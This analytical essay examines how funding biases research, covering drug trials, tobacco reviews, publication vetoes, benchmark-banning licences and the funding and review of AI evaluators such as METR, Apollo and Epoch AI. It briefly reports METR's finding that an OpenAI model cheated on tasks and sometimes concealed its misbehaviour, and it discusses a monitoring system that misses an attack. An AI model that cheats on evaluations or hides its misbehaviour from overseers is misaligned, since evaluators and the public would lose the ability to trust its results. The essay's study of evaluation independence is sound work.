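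Oostrom estimated β, the effect of sponsorship, at 0.17 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across rating scales. The average advantage of a treatment over its comparator was 0.35, so the sponsorship effect was about half as large. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of showing a statistically significant advantage by 10 percentage points from a base of 24%, and its chance of being the most effective treatment in the trial by 28 points from a base of 39%.

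Companies' tendency to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when a lucky result may have helped the drug reach the market, explains little of the effect. The estimate fell by 15% when Oostrom used only trials published after a drug's approval, and to 0.14 after an adjustment for the time since approval. The effect was larger, at 0.25, among pairs where all the trials had industry funding, which makes sense if rival companies each shift results in favor of their own drug.

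Most of the evidence comes from antidepressants. The estimate for antipsychotics alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the antidepressant figure, so it doesn't show how much the dosing choices that Heres and colleagues criticised mattered. Oostrom used the same outcome measure for every antidepressant trial, whichever outcome the report had emphasised. This makes the comparison fairer but removes the effect of favourable wording, so people who read only abstracts may encounter a bigger bias than 0.17.

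### The trials missing from the journals

Most of the effect Oostrom found seems to come from unpublished trials. Researchers can identify such trials from a list held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which companies cannot edit afterwards. Companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, specify the methods in advance, and submit the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

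| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published reports presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. Unpublished trials and favourable rewriting contributed about equally to the difference. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) to be positive, so leaving trials out raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. Presenting 11 disappointing trials as successes raised it to 94%. Each of those 11 journal articles highlighted a positive result other than the main outcome the researchers had originally chosen.

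The drugs worked, but less well than in the published reports. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in those reports and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was 32% larger. For individual drugs, it was 11% to 69% larger.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, and they had no independent trials for comparison. Oostrom helps with both problems by comparing drugs with and without a sponsor in the trial. Trials with good results for the sponsor's drug were much more likely to be published than trials with poor ones, while the link was weak for drugs without a sponsor. If editors' dislike of dull results were the main cause, it should have held back the independent trials too.

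Estimating how much of the sponsorship effect comes from missing trials requires some guesswork, because most of those trials are unavailable. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom had, each counted once, reduced the effect by 20%. But of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that about three trials are missing for every one available. If three are missing for every trial in the data, and they resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%. If three are missing only for every unpublished trial in the data, it falls by about half. Oostrom describes this as a back-of-the-envelope exercise with large margins of error.

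Visible differences in trial design explained only 4% of the effect, with a confidence interval from −38% to 45%. Sponsored and other trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients. This seems to conflict with the emphasis Heres and colleagues put on dosing, but Oostrom's method already holds the choice of rival drug constant. The data also don't include everything a designer can adjust, such as how closely doctors monitor patients or what other illnesses the patients have.

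The problem has since become smaller. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. They found that publication had inflated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, from 0.24 to 0.29, half the inflation in the earlier study. Seven of the 15 negative trials were published as negative. In 2005, medical journals began requiring advance registration of trials, and Oostrom's sponsorship effect also shrank after that.

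### Better drugs and better trials

Companies can reasonably reply that a high success rate is a sign of competence. They know their products well and put money into the promising ones, so their trials should succeed more often than other people's. They can also afford large, well-run trials, and a larger trial is more likely to detect a real benefit.

Part of the reply is correct. Heres and colleagues praised the industry trials they reviewed for their data management, regular audits and knowledge of the drugs, and noted that independent trials had as few as nine patients per group. Oostrom confirmed that companies choose more effective drugs to test. They also choose weaker drugs to test them against, which the reply leaves out. Neither choice can explain the 0.17, because that figure comes from comparisons of the same pair of drugs. Larger trials cannot explain it either, because size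 makes a real effect easier to detect but does not make it bigger on average.

The reply does weaken evidence that consists only of success rates. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those that combined industry money with other sources. This difference could have arisen because companies influenced the trials they controlled completely, or because public funders joined the riskier projects.

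In some fields, sponsored studies even find smaller effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found greater benefits in those without industry money. Yet the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 sponsored studies and 21 of 28 others, a difference small enough to be chance. Before human trials, an inflated result could cost a company a great deal of money by leading it to pay for trials of a drug that doesn't work.

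### Reviews of passive smoking

The largest gap between sponsored and independent work is in tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

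Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, after adjusting for the articles' quality, topic, year and peer review. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Without the adjustments, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, and

(29/2) ÷ (10/65) ≈ 94.

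BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviews by authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. Reviews by authors with industry ties reached this conclusion 94% of the time, compared with 13% for other reviews, so they were about seven times as likely to reach it. That is still far above the ratios found in drug research. Cochrane found that medical reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews (risk ratio 1.98).

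The odds ratio could be this large even if money changed nobody's mind. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts from earlier histories that the tobacco industry looked for scientists who already doubted the dangers of smoking, then paid them and publicised their views. This recruitment resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner describe. The effect on people who relied on the reviews was the same either way, and they could seldom allow for the funding because three quarters of the articles did not disclose its source.

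### What the tobacco money was for

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders can read about the sponsors' purposes directly instead of inferring them from the results, as they must in most industries. Bero uses these documents in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, to show that the companies' main aim was to create controversy about the risks of their products. In 1978 a polling firm advised the industry's trade association that the long-run answer to worries about passive smoking was to develop and publicise medical evidence that it did no harm. Notes from a 1988 meeting in London record a Philip Morris proposal for teams of scientists in key countries who would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive".

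As evidence linking cigarettes to cancer accumulated in the 1950s, the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded the heads of the largest US tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to avoid it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. This research could be sound and still help the companies. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, for example, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

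Lawyers often decided what research the tobacco industry funded. Bero describes law firms with tobacco clients that paid for studies of other possible causes of disease, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets. At the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, the legal department controlled who saw internal scientific reports and tried to protect them from disclosure in court. In 1981, the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, document how the industry then set out to produce a credible alternative study to refute his finding.

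Bero also has an interest here, as grants from the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme for research on tobacco-related disease supported the work. Bero co-authored the 2017 Cochrane review too, so the drug and tobacco evidence may be less independent of each other than it looks. But the tobacco companies had a full opportunity to contest this account in court. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil racketeering case brought by the US government, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the main cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke. Kessler found that the jointly funded research bodies were part of the scheme. The companies had promised disinterested research into smoking and health, while their lawyers steered some of the money to projects that would help in litigation and public relations. An appeals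 court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

### Selling a benefit and disputing a harm

Drug companies need research to convince regulators that their products work, which takes several positive trials that will stand up to inspection. Cigarette makers already had their products on the market and only needed the question of harm to stay unresolved. An inconclusive study served that purpose as well as one that found no harm, and inconclusive studies are easy to produce.

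A major European study found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%. Suppose an honest researcher looks for that effect in two groups of equal size, large enough to produce about 100 cases of cancer among people who live with non-smokers and 116 among people who live with smokers. The expected strength of the evidence, measured in standard errors, is

ln(1.16) / √(1/100 + 1/116) ≈ 1.09.

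By convention, a result counts as statistically significant when its test statistic exceeds 1.96. This study has only about a 19% chance of reaching that threshold, so about four times out of five it will report no significant link between passive smoking and cancer. With ten times as many cases, the chance rises to 93%. A sponsor that wants to find no link can therefore fund small studies. Nobody involved has to behave dishonestly, as long as readers mistake "no significant effect" for "no effect".

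Bias from a grant for sound research on an unrelated subject is harder to measure than bias in drug trials. Oostrom could compare sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same pill, but no such comparison would reveal the grant's influence. Many companies also want research to show both that their products work and that they are safe. A drug maker wants its trials to show a clear benefit and no significant side effects, and an AI developer wants high scores for ability and reassuring findings on safety.

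### Technology companies and the tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies, much as tobacco companies did, use academic funding to look responsible, influence universities, shape researchers' questions and find sympathetic experts. They examined the published career histories of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI among the large technology companies.

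| Professors | Direct funding from a large technology company, where known | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The figures show that ties are common, but not that companies singled out ethics researchers, since 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding, also 58%, had received company money. The funding of another 16 ethics researchers is unknown, so the true share among ethics researchers could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The 97% figure includes internships and scholarships from years earlier, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these consciously bias anyone.

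More importantly, they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their paper shows a widespread conflict of interest but does not measure the effect of sponsorship. On their broadest definition, a comparison would be almost impossible, since only one of the 33 ethics researchers with a known history had no ties. This limits the study, but it is also concerning, because a field with hardly any researchers without ties has no good way to check whether those ties matter.

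Their evidence of actual influence comes mostly from individual cases. Google told its scientists in internal documents to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain subjects. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies had founded to study good practice, because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. These cases resemble episodes in the tobacco industry's history. However, a company's control over its own staff is weaker evidence that it influences professors who receive its grants.

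The comparison has other weaknesses, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Cigarettes kill their users, while most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. The damage from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer. The case against the tobacco industry also rests on documents that reveal its intentions. No lawsuit had produced a comparable archive from technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies intend to manipulate academics. They argue that funding can distort research even without that intent.

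The tobacco analogy is also open to objection because Abdalla and Abdalla chose it partly for the negative gut reaction it provokes, which they hoped would make academics look at their own funding more critically. Early readers had been defensive and had insisted that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla make the good point that medical journals also had peer review, which did not solve the problem there. But disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence of how much a Google grant changes a computer scientist's findings, and readers who start from that feeling may assume they already know the answer.

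Drug research is probably a better guide to AI evaluation than tobacco research, since AI developers, like drug companies, sell products that people want and must show that those products work. When it suits them, technology companies accept that sponsorship can bias research. Google once dismissed critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit group, solely because its rival Oracle had helped pay for it.

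## Who decides whether an unwelcome finding is published?

Turner and colleagues counted the antidepressant trials missing from medical journals, but they could not tell who had kept them out. The contract between sponsor and researcher often determines who decides whether to publish, but outsiders rarely see it. The contract may give the sponsor a publication veto, the power to stop or delay a report. In a well-documented case from the 1990s, a drug company held back a university study of its product for years.

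### The levothyroxine study

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that other versions were not equivalent. According to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Flint approached the pharmacist Betty Dong at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1987 to prove that claim. Dong had recently named Synthroid as one of two preferred products, and she and Flint both expected the results to favor it.

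The contract that Dong signed in 1988 made the study's data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university did not allow such terms. Its rules gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a draft, and another 60 if the sponsor wanted to file a patent. But the administration never reviewed the contract, and Dong thought the clause was routine.

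Each patient took Synthroid and three rival preparations in random order, for at least six weeks each, and the investigators did not know which one a patient was taking. By the end of 1990 the results showed that the four were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study, although its own representatives had inspected it about three times a year. Two university investigations found only minor problems. *JAMA* accepted the paper in November 1994. Dong withdrew it twelve days before its publication date because the university's lawyers had reversed their earlier advice and said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

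While Dong's team had to stay silent, company employees reanalyzed the team's data and published the opposite conclusion in a journal that one of them helped to edit. They did not credit the researchers. The company stopped blocking Dong's paper only after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996 and the FDA concluded that November that the company had marketed Synthroid misleadingly. *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Boots had received the results.

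Dong's team estimated that switching to the other preparations could save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that this assumed only half of all prescriptions would change. Over six years the total exceeds $2 billion, much of which would have come from Synthroid's sales. The Nation later reported that the company had offered nearly $100 million to settle a class action on behalf of Synthroid users. These figures are rough, but they suggest the delay earned the company far more than the lawsuit was likely to cost it.

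The company's president maintained that the study was flawed and would have endangered millions of patients. Rennie, a deputy editor of *JAMA* who also worked at Dong's university, rejected most of the criticism but conceded that hormone levels in individual patients had differed even though the averages were similar. The veto prevented scientists from arguing about this in print, because the company could publish its objections but Dong could not publish the evidence.

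### How often sponsors can block publication

In *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (2006), Gøtzsche and colleagues looked for similar terms in the protocols of 44 Danish trials from 1994 and 1995. Protocols are the detailed plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 contained other constraints, which included a right to review the manuscript or to have the sponsor's views represented in it, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). None of the 44 published articles mentioned any of these constraints. They were about as common in 2004, when 27 of 44 protocols gave the sponsor ownership of the data, approval of the manuscript, or both, and 14 contained other constraints.

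The study shows what sponsors could do, but not how often they did it. The 1990s sample included only published trials, so the study could not have found any that a sponsor had suppressed.

*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013. Companies could constrain publication in 29 of the 32 trials they fully sponsored, but in only one of the 10 they partly sponsored. The constraints ranged from a right to read the draft to a right to delay publication. In 31% of all the trials, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. No patient consent form mentioned the constraints.

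Researchers admit to suppression much less often than they sign contracts that permit it. In a survey of 2,100 American life scientists that Rennie cites, 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about 5% of the whole group, said that one aim was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay, and some respondents may not have admitted their reasons.

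### Trial registration

Medicine's main remedy is to make a trial's existence public before anyone knows the result. Researchers enter the trial's purpose, design and main outcome in a searchable public register. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* summarises the legal duties that followed in 2007 and 2016. For certain trials, researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of finishing the main data collection.

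A register can discourage suppression even if some results stay secret. Take 1,000 AI models, half of them safe, and evaluators who are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of hiring several evaluators. Suppose that sponsors have half the models tested, whether safe or not, and publish only favourable reports. Of the 250 safe models tested, 50 receive an unfavourable report that stays hidden, and so do 200 of the 250 unsafe ones. Without a register, a reader cannot tell these 250 models from the 500 that nobody tested. The chance that a model without a report is safe is then

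(50 + 250) / (250 + 500) = 40%.

If a register lists every test, readers can distinguish untested models from tested models with no published report. An untested model still has a 50% chance of being safe, but a tested model with no report has only a 20% chance (50/250). Withholding the report then damages the product's reputation almost as much as publishing it would.

Gaps in the real register weaken this inference. The register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but most of them fall outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that only 36% of completed trials from 2007 had posted results, though this was more than in earlier years.

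Registration also limits how researchers can present a disappointing trial that they publish, because readers can check which outcome they had planned to measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US public body, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

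Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials also showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present that as the main result, the later success rate would have been at least 48%, close to the earlier rate.

This before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. The trials switch from unregistered to registered at the year 2000, so anything else that changed around then could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers started most of the earlier ones.

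The outcomes that trials measured also changed, but this doesn't explain the fall in the success rate. In a rough sorting of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, more than half of the earlier ones measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, while most later ones counted heart attacks, strokes, deaths and similar events, which are harder to prevent. Among trials that counted such events, the success rate still dropped from about half to 1 in 21.

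The study is also only indirect evidence about publication vetoes. A public body paid for the trials and researchers published most of them, so the comparison concerns the choice of headline result, not whether whole studies went unpublished. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which suggests that they can take part without blocking the publication of disappointing results when somebody else is in charge.

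### Licences that forbid benchmarks

A software company can restrict publication of tests it never commissioned through the licence its customers must accept. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database programs. Oracle's was very slow, and eWeek reports that the company's head, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's department chair. Oracle then added a licence term forbidding users to publish benchmarks of its databases. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, say that this "DeWitt clause" became standard among database companies. It is a main reason why research papers often replace product names with labels like "DBMS-X".

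Some AI companies use similar terms. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers of its AI coding tools to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". In May 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) barred business customers from using tools to benchmark its products at all, and allowed xAI to close violators' accounts immediately.

By October, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) was the company offering xAI's Grok models to businesses, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) no longer contain that ban. Instead, they classify "performance information relating to the Services" as the company's confidential information, which customers must generally keep secret until five years after the agreement ends. A customer may therefore be able to run a benchmark but not publish the scores. The terms exempt information that a customer develops independently,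 but it is unclear whether this covers the customer's own test results.

Even a clause that a court would not enforce can deter a researcher who needs an account with the developer. SpaceXSI can end an agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and anyone studying a closed model would then lose access to it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. It reported that companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who reported flaws.

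Vendors have a legitimate worry about bad benchmarks. The commissioned test that switched off half of AMD's processor shows how easily the wrong settings can make a rival's product perform worse. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* explains how the database company PlanetScale tried to address this concern when it dropped its DeWitt clause. Customers may publish results if they use a fair method, disclose everything others need to repeat the test, and let PlanetScale benchmark their products in return.

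Databricks, where Olsson and Xin worked, made a similar offer to competitors. It had just set a record on a standard database benchmark, so it had a commercial reason to welcome comparisons. But conditions like PlanetScale's apply equally to good and bad results, whereas requiring the vendor's consent lets it block only the bad ones.

### When a developer reviews the draft

Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get more access to a closed model than ordinary customers have. The research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post".

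OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the evaluation for confidential material and not interfere with its conclusions. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone after the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

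METR had attached the same notice about approval to its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed from the report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Readers of the 44 Danish trials got no comparable information about the sponsors' rights.

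OpenAI approved some unflattering findings. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. This suggests that the review worked as agreed. The findings are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a conclusion that threatened a product launch, because METR's overall verdict on the model was fairly reassuring. Also, if a developer blocked a report, the public would not know it existed.

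The agreement determines whether a developer's review can only remove secrets or can also change conclusions. The developer has little power over the findings if it may object only to specified kinds of information, by a deadline, and the evaluator has the final say on everything else. A general right of approval lets the developer hold up a report for any reason, including embarrassment.

Sometimes the unwelcome finding is itself the secret. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's monitoring system misses one kind of attack. Publishing the attack method would help attackers, but removing the whole passage would hide the most important result. A fair redaction would remove the method but keep the statement that a serious gap exists.

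Evaluators can avoid these negotiations by working without the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that did not involve the company, so DeepSeek had no draft to approve. But an evaluator working this way sees only what the developer has already released.

### What developers want to protect

The case for confidentiality is strongest for the models themselves. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that competitors could benefit from details of their design and training. Information about safeguards could also help people bypass them.

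*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks from giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Google supported the project, and staff from AI developers took part in its workshops, but the risks are plausible regardless of who lists them. Most of them arise from access, not from publishing a report. They justify supervised workspaces and accounts that expire, but they are a much weaker reason for a developer to control what an evaluator writes.

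Developers also worry that evaluators working inside a company will find improprieties that expose it to lawsuits or bad publicity, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because finding improprieties is part of an independent evaluator's job.

### Safe harbours, review periods and private data

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such promises from many companies, along with legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for those who test AI models. In a Stanford HAI brief, the letter's organisers ask policymakers to make this protection a priority.

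Safe harbours would mainly help researchers with ordinary accounts. They would not give anyone the deeper access that METR had, and they would offer little protection if the developer alone decided who had acted in good faith.

Charnock and colleagues propose that, when evaluators have deeper access, the developer see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, which the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, also requires, and would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. The table compares this arrangement with others for reviewing or approving a report.

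| Arrangement | What the sponsor or developer may do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Flint's contract with Dong, 1988 | Refuse consent to publish any of the data | No limit |
| University of California rules at the time | Comment on the draft, or ask for time to file a patent | 30 days, plus 60 for a patent |
| OpenAI's agreement with METR, 2026 | Block conclusions based on non-public information; by informal understanding, remove only secrets | No limit disclosed |
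| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Redact narrowly defined sensitive information | Detailed reports at least every quarter |

Deadlines matter more for AI models than they did for Synthroid, which had been on sale since 1958. Developers replace models so often that a delay of a few months can make a report useless to buyers.

Evaluators have secrets of their own. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, which would raise the score without making the model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting conflict in terms of sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. A "mutual privacy problem" exists when

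P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, while the developer may ask to see the test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues found that current arrangements for outside testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy, and they explore cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to protect both the evaluator and the developer. An evaluator that never sees a model's weights cannot leak them, so the developer would have less reason to insist on approving the report. The developer could still object to the score, so the contract would have to prevent it from blocking publication for that reason.

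## Who pays for evaluations of frontier AI models, and has it changed the results?

Developers of frontier models pay some of their outside evaluators and give others free access. The table compares five of the best-known evaluators. The details about Irregular come from ComplexDiscovery, an online publication, and those about Arena's finances come from a news report. The rest comes from the organisations themselves.

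| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Do developers pay it? | Free access or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | No | Model access and free tokens from developers |
| Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Yes, generally at market rates | Employee-like access inside OpenAI during a 2026 pilot |
| Irregular | Clients and investors | Yes; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are clients | Models not yet open to the public |
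| Epoch AI | Donations, plus commissioned work | Yes, for particular projects | None listed; a donor pays for computing |
| Arena | Paid evaluations and investors | Yes | Unreleased models for anonymous testing |

METR has the strictest funding rule. It accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Foundations, individuals and the UK's AISI support it instead. The rule on employees seems fairly new, because METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously wrote that the organisation was open to donations from AI lab staff other than senior decision-makers.

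Barnes also named free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. METR describes the free tokens it receives as significant but does not state their monetary value. They probably matter more as tests get longer. AISI has let models process 50 million tokens on a single cybersecurity task, and an evaluator without free tokens would have to buy that many from the developer.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly pursue aims of their own, thinks developers should pay for evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo's general policy of charging a fair market price. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in that developer's evaluation.

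Two months after publishing these rules, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had previously relied on philanthropy, including a grant of $2,178,700 that Open Philanthropy recommended. Investors are now paying for a separate team to build software that monitors AI agents. Apollo wants to sell the software first to leading developers and users of agents, which could include developers whose models it evaluates.

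Apollo's published rules don't obviously cover software sales, which are neither grants nor investments. Selling the product also gives Apollo an interest in alarming findings, as it would any security vendor. Apollo has reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, and plans a second. Six of its staff are spending four months inside OpenAI and will publish two reports. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the staff's right to explain what the reports can and cannot establish, but doesn't say who pays for the work.

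Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, is funded by both donations and paid work for AI companies. The donations with stated amounts on its *Funders* page total roughly $50 million, about 96% of which came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but does not publish what each paid. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do and puts any profit into its own research.

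Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. This gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success, though a bad score for one model would hardly affect its savings.

Arena's finances have changed the most. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in which members of the public compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, started selling detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualized revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so they can easily cut back.

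LMArena promised to rank every released model by the same method, whatever its commercial interests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already criticised a similar arrangement at Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. It suggested that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch did not say in the announcement that OpenAI had paid for it. The public learned this in December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Epoch updated its paper then, but still did not say that OpenAI could see the problems.

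Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no comparable chance to study them.

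More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. Epoch had not systematically told them about OpenAI, and many did not know the project had any corporate sponsor. The Decoder reported that the contributors had believed only Epoch would use their work. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could disclose the company's role publicly, but Epoch conceded that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project.

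OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no public evidence shows that it trained on them. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model or prompt and keeping whichever scores best.

The holdout set offers a way to check. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 250 fully visible problems than on the other 50, and competitors' models did not, that would suggest an unfair advantage. However, 50 problems give only a rough answer. For a model that solves about half the problems in each group, the standard error of the difference is

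√(0.25/250 + 0.25/50) ≈ 7.7 percentage points.

A gap would have to exceed about 15 points to be statistically significant, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed. This check also could not have been part of the December announcement, because Epoch was still finalising the holdout set when it published its explanation. OpenAI would also have the text of the held-out problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

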